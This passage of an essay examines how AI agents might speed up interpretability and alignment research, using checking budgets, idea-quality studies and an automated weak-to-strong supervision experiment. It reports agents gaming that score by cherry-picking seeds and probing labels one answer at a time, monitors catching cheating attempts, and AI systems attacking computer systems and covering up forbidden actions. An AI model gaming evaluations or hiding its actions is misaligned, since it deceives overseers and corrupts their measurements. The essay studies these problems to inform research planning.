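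The sycophancy project shows which parts are left. Suppose an agent reports that a direction at layer 18 causes sycophancy. Ablating it reduces how often the model agrees with users' mistaken opinions from 62% to 41%, while ablating random directions changes almost nothing. A critic agent reruns the code, gets the same numbers, and confirms that the ablation happened and that no test question appears in the training data.

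One of the researchers then wonders whether the direction has anything to do with flattery, so she asks for the same test with users whose opinions are correct. Agreement falls from 90% to 69%, the same drop of 21 percentage points as in the first test. The direction therefore probably tracks agreement in general, and the first report drew the wrong conclusion from correct numbers.

The ten hours of checking in the project's budget might divide like this:

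| Check | Hours | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code and comparing the numbers | 1.5 | routine |
| Confirming that the code ran every experiment in the report | 1 | routine |
| Looking for test questions in the training data | 0.5 | routine |
| Repeating the test with new seeds and random directions | 2 | routine |
| Running the test with correct opinions | 1 | routine |
| Thinking of rival explanations and ways to separate them | 2 | judgement |
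| Deciding whether the prompts measure sycophancy | 1 | judgement |
| Deciding what the results support | 1 | judgement |

If agents do the six routine hours of checking ten times faster, checking takes 4.6 hours instead of ten. The whole project then takes 50.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.98, compared with 1.79 when people do all the checking. Either way, checking takes far less than the 54 hours at which agents would stop saving labour.

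Checking isn't much of a bottleneck for a single project, but it becomes one when agents produce many results. Ten reports like this one would need 40 hours of human judgement, even if agents did all the routine checks instantly. A laboratory can reduce that time by adding the test with correct opinions to its standard checklist, so that nobody has to think of it again. This helps only with confounds that somebody has already noticed, and a project on a new behaviour will usually have others.

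## Choosing what to investigate

Before an agent can run an experiment, somebody has to choose the behaviour to study and the explanation to test, and later somebody has to decide when to give up. Nanda counts all of this as research taste, a term he uses for any open-ended choice without an obvious right answer. *Research Taste Exercises* (Chris Olah, 2021) defines it more narrowly, roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Because agents may be good at one kind of choice and poor at another, Nanda's definition is more useful for working out what they can take over.

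### Learning taste from feedback

| Choice | Example | When researchers learn whether they chose well |
|---|---|---|
| Field-level direction | Training SAEs or studying neurons directly | After years |
| Hypothesis | One direction makes the model agree with users | After weeks or months |
| Next experiment | Repeating the ablation with users who are right | After hours or days |
| When to stop | Dropping a project after three weak results | Often never |

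A researcher who abandons a project rarely finds out what another month of work would have shown, which makes stopping especially hard to learn.

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which starts out bad and improves with many varied examples. People quickly get better at designing experiments and reading plots because feedback arrives within minutes or days. They are slower to learn which ideas are worth a project, since each example can take months. He thinks mentors may speed up learning more than anything else. A trainee can guess what the mentor will advise, compare the guess with the answer, and learn from the difference without running an experiment.

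Faster experiments should supply more examples. In the earlier calculation, automation raised two researchers' output from 24 projects a year to about 43, so they would find out more often whether a hypothesis held up. Feedback on which directions the field should pursue would speed up much less, because it depends on whether other people can build on the results.

Researchers may also learn less from each example. Nanda advises them to write down a prediction before seeing a result, and afterwards to ask whether luck, execution or judgement explains the outcome. Someone who opens ten reports from agents at once has probably not predicted any of the results. And when a bug keeps the code from testing an idea, as happened in Chanin's overnight search, a researcher who trusts the report wrongly concludes that a good idea is bad.

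### AI ideas before and after people carried them out

The best controlled evidence on AI research ideas comes from language model research outside interpretability. In a blind comparison at Stanford, experts judged AI-generated ideas more novel than ideas from human experts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

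In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out one such idea, assigned at random. Humans had come up with 19 of the ideas and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the other 24, but the researchers weren't told the source. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up the results, which 58 expert reviewers scored blind.

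| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects these differences were not statistically significant, so the AI ideas may not have been worse than the human ones.

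Part of the drop could come from how the agent chose its ideas. Picking the most attractive of thousands of descriptions favours ideas that look better than they are, just as the best of 480 probes looks better than it is. People also spent longer on human ideas, averaging 113 hours against 94 for AI ideas, although reviewers rated the code equally good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also long out of date.

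The study also found that, on most measures, the scores experts gave an idea before anyone carried it out were only weakly correlated with its scores afterwards. Among the AI-generated ideas, those that experts had found most exciting even tended to score lower on excitement after execution. A laboratory that has agents write proposals and senior researchers pick the best should therefore expect many wrong picks.

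Models might learn to make these forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark before anyone tests either. The training examples come from public leaderboards, so the method suits fields where leaderboard scores can show which idea is better, and interpretability has few such leaderboards.

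### Comparing proposals with what researchers published

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested newer models against the choices researchers actually made. They gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with about 11,600 papers that people published between January and August 2026.

A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another comparison by a language model checked whether similar proposals and papers agreed under each heading. Rare agreements counted for more, with a weight of

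w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper under that heading. If half of them do, the weight is 1, and if one in 32 does, it is 5.

On this measure, the agents' proposals matched the human papers only 18% as much as the human papers matched one another. Agents often found the same problems and motivations as people, but much less often the same approaches and plans. When agents generated more proposals, up to 17 times as many, the match improved at first, then levelled off well below the human level.

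An unusual proposal might be an opportunity that everybody missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this with blind expert reviews, and the proposals with no counterpart in human papers got the lowest scores. But the experts were judging ideas that nobody had carried out, and Si and colleagues found that such judgments predict results poorly.

When agents received only the general area of machine-learning systems as a topic, Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025, scored 4.3% on matching ideas. Two models from July 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 1.4% and 0.9%. Either the newer models are worse at choosing research, or the score depends on something besides taste, such as whether proposals are vague enough to resemble many papers. Several of the models were small and cheap, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

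### Nine agents and a numerical score

Agents need less foresight if they can test their ideas and learn from the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which they could. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

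PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its performance after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own methods, sharing code and findings. They reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

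The comparison favors the agents. The researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede in the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the repeated scoring made the test set work more like a set for tuning. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the ones that happened to score well. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they disqualified the cheating they detected.

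The results on new data are a better guide. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. Another of their top methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When Anthropic tried one leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

Before the agents started, people chose the problem and how to score it, and picked two models small enough that a training run took less than two hours. They also built the datasets, removed the shortcuts they could foresee, and wrote the baseline methods. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples.

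The starting directions made a large difference. Without them, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches and progressed more slowly, although they still nearly tripled the human score. Wen and colleagues sorted ideas into 11 families and measured their variety with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Nine agents in nine families give an entropy of 3.17 bits, and nine agents in one family give zero.

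More detailed guidance hurt the agents' results. They did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because the agents could no longer run a quick test before committing to a full one. The useful guidance at this stage was nine short hints, which a researcher could write in an afternoon. Designing the datasets and the score to prevent cheating took far more care, and the agents still found ways to cheat.

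### Why direction might stay with people

Choosing a question takes few of a project's hours, but the value of the rest depends on it. In the sycophancy budget, choosing and reading take 12 of 100 hours, and a pointless question wastes the other 88. If agents are poor at choosing questions but take over more of the other work, the same number of people will have to choose questions for more projects.

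The unwritten background knowledge that agents lack on single tasks also matters for choosing a direction, because it includes why earlier attempts failed. One interpretability researcher has to send agents back to the project's documents about a quarter of the time, because the agents revert to the standard techniques in their training data. Better notes can fix some of this, but researchers often don't realise that a piece of background matters until an agent gets it wrong.

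Agents' tendency to follow the literature could also narrow a field. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. For one of these, sycophancy, 98% of its proposals were versions of a single published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude made a useful improvement to the technique by steering the model's activations to get cleaner examples, but people had already chosen the method.

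### Why timelines might shrink anyway

Automation reduces the time researchers lose when they choose a bad question. With automation, the sycophancy project takes 56 hours, including checking, so a pointless question wastes 44 hours of work after the choosing and reading, down from 88. Researchers can therefore try ideas they would once have rejected, and agents can suggest some of those ideas.

Anthropic goes further and suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Wen and colleagues say that if only the final result matters, it is debatable whether researchers need taste or just diversity. Their agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

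How far volume can replace taste depends mainly on the cost of recognising a good result. Suppose a researcher picks ideas that work 20% of the time, and an agent picks ideas that work 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the success rate. For a 90% chance of finding one, the researcher needs 11 attempts and the agent needs 114. If each attempt costs $20 and a program scores it, the extra 103 attempts cost about $2,000, which is less than the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents in October. If somebody has to spend an hour judging each result, they cost 103 hours, slightly more than the entire sycophancy project did without agents.

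Generating many ideas is even less attractive when the score is unreliable. Suppose all the good ideas and 5% of the useless ones pass the test. About 83% of the researcher's passing ideas would then be good, compared with 29% of the agent's.

### A question with a score and a question about meaning

For the sycophancy project, a narrow question would be which training method most reduces agreement with mistaken users without making the model worse at other tasks. A program can score every attempt, and there is fairly strong evidence that agents need little human taste to answer questions like this. In Anthropic's follow-up, Claude found improvements for all ten failures, and its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen.

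On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their proposals, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of testing and revising than for Claude having better ideas. Someone still has to protect the score from cheating, since a monitoring model found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Once the score is reliable, agents can choose most of the hypotheses and experiments, and the work should finish sooner.

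The direction found in the sycophancy project could represent flattery, deference to users, or agreement in general. Agents can propose all three explanations and run tests to distinguish them, but they can't tell from a score that the right explanation is missing from the list.

One method from the nine agents trained probes on the strong model's activations to find a direction that separates true answers from false ones, then used that direction to decide which training examples to trust. It reached a PGR of 0.93. That score depended on the final model's answers, so the method could score well whether the direction represented truth or something correlated with truth in the data.

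In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that misreading a small piece of evidence sent the whole field of interpretability in the wrong direction. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They took this as evidence of superposition, the idea that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they don't have enough neurons to keep them separate. If networks do this, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying them, which is what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are for.

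Cammarata, now at Goodfire, thinks he and Olah misread the circuit. No later part of the network recovered the car from the dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there for later use, and he knows of no other published circuit that shows the pattern they thought they had found. He also found that ordinary improvements to the old image model's design made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before.

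He calls this a working hypothesis, and the share of neurons that count as interpretable depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. But if he is right, a thousand agents training better SAEs in 2024 would have made progress on a problem that was mostly a misunderstanding. Agents could have helped someone who already doubted the premise. Cammarata trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, and such experiments are much easier to attempt when agents can run them.

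### Could most of interpretability have a score?

Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, argues that agents will probably be able to automate interpretability research because people can find ways to verify its progress automatically. He proposes judging a method by whether it helps with tasks whose answers are hard to predict from a model's behaviour but easy to check. Two such tasks are predicting which new training examples would improve a model most and estimating how well the model could perform after a search for the best prompt.

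In Pfau's scheme, one agent examines the model and develops a method using a set of training tasks. Another agent then works on different tasks, with and without the method. The reward is higher if the method makes the answers more accurate or reduces the computation they need. A trick that works on only one task earns little, because the first agent never sees the tasks used for scoring. Pfau thinks that about 25 tasks might be enough.

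He insists on answers that a program can verify, because agents rewarded by a language-model judge could learn the judge's biases. This rules out some of the tasks that matter most for safety, such as finding situations where a model behaves badly in ways that only another model can recognise. He also doubts that a method developed on short inputs would reveal a model that is scheming towards a long-term goal. He points out that the difficulty elsewhere in alignment research is often making a vague concept precise, and nobody can write down a metric for that in advance.

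Pfau counts any method that looks inside a model and beats purely behavioural methods as interpretability, whether or not it gives people an explanation. His own forecasts show how much this matters. He gives these probabilities for where progress would stall for a year after agents first succeed:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A complete, understandable account of the network | 5% |
| A partial account that explains much of its performance | 35% |
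| A collection of separate tools with no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that never look inside the model win on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

His estimates for the third and fourth outcomes add up to a 40% chance that agents would do well on the score without teaching people much about how models work. His argument is therefore strongest for interpretability as a source of useful tools, and much weaker for questions about what a model's parts mean.

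Pfau expects that creating new paradigms will require agents that can do work that takes people 40 to 1,000 hours. He assumed that time horizons would double every 100 to 250 days, and forecast with 66% confidence that automation would arrive between 2027 and 2030. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is near the fast end of his range. Public models have reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At METR's rate, they would reach 40 hours around January 2027 and 1,000 hours around the middle of 2028. OpenAI's success rates on real work imply a time horizon of about two hours, and from that starting point models would reach 40 hours in early 2028 and 1,000 hours in mid-2029.

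Both calculations are consistent with his forecast, but they assume that creating a paradigm resembles a very long version of the tasks METR measures. That assumption would hold if Pfau's scoring scheme worked, because agents could then check their progress. Without such a scheme, an agent could work competently for 1,000 hours on a question that did not need answering.

### Two teams that changed direction

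In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now concentrated on specific problems in making advanced AI safe. To avoid fooling itself about its progress, the team would measure it on proxy tasks, which have checkable results that bear on the real goal.

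The team gave its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024, as an example of what had gone wrong. It had hoped that SAEs would give a readable account of any activation. In the first six months after Anthropic's early SAE results, it mainly solved basic problems and found designs that reproduced activations with less error. But Nanda and colleagues admit that they did not know how small the error had to be, or whether a smaller error was evidence that SAEs were useful.

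Faster coding would have lowered that error sooner. If half the work was routine and agents did that half ten times faster, six months of SAE work would have taken about 3.3 months. The team could have noticed the problem earlier, or spent the other 2.7 months trying more designs, encouraged by the steadily falling error.

The team learned far more when it tested what SAEs were supposed to make possible. It had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Writing and running that comparison is largely routine, and agents could now do it quickly. People who had begun to doubt their own measure of success decided to judge SAEs this way, and to change the team's plans when SAEs did poorly.

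Some people had reached that conclusion without the experiments. One commenter on the announcement had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable. Another feared that the new approach would overcorrect. He argued that people usually can't predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that asking for a payoff within ten years would have discouraged Newton and Darwin. More SAE experiments would do little to settle this disagreement, because it is about how science advances.

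Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change a year later. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read a model's written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without written reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did it.

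These reasons came largely from changes in the models and their behavior. Writing analysis code ten times faster would not have let the team predict in 2024 which problems would be urgent in 2026. Automation may even require such choices more often, because if it speeds up model development, the questions worth asking about new models will change sooner.

Faster negative results can still lead researchers to change direction sooner. Suppose DeepMind's comparison between SAE probes and ordinary probes had taken three months in early 2024, and half of that was routine work. Agents would have cut it to about seven weeks. If the team had thought of the comparison at the start of the project instead of six months in, they would have saved far more time, even without agents.

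Acting on fast negative results is also risky. If a bug hides a real effect in one experiment out of five, a team that drops a research direction after one failed experiment will wrongly abandon a fifth of its good ones. If a second agent independently repeated the experiment, it would catch some of these bugs, but not the ones both agents share.
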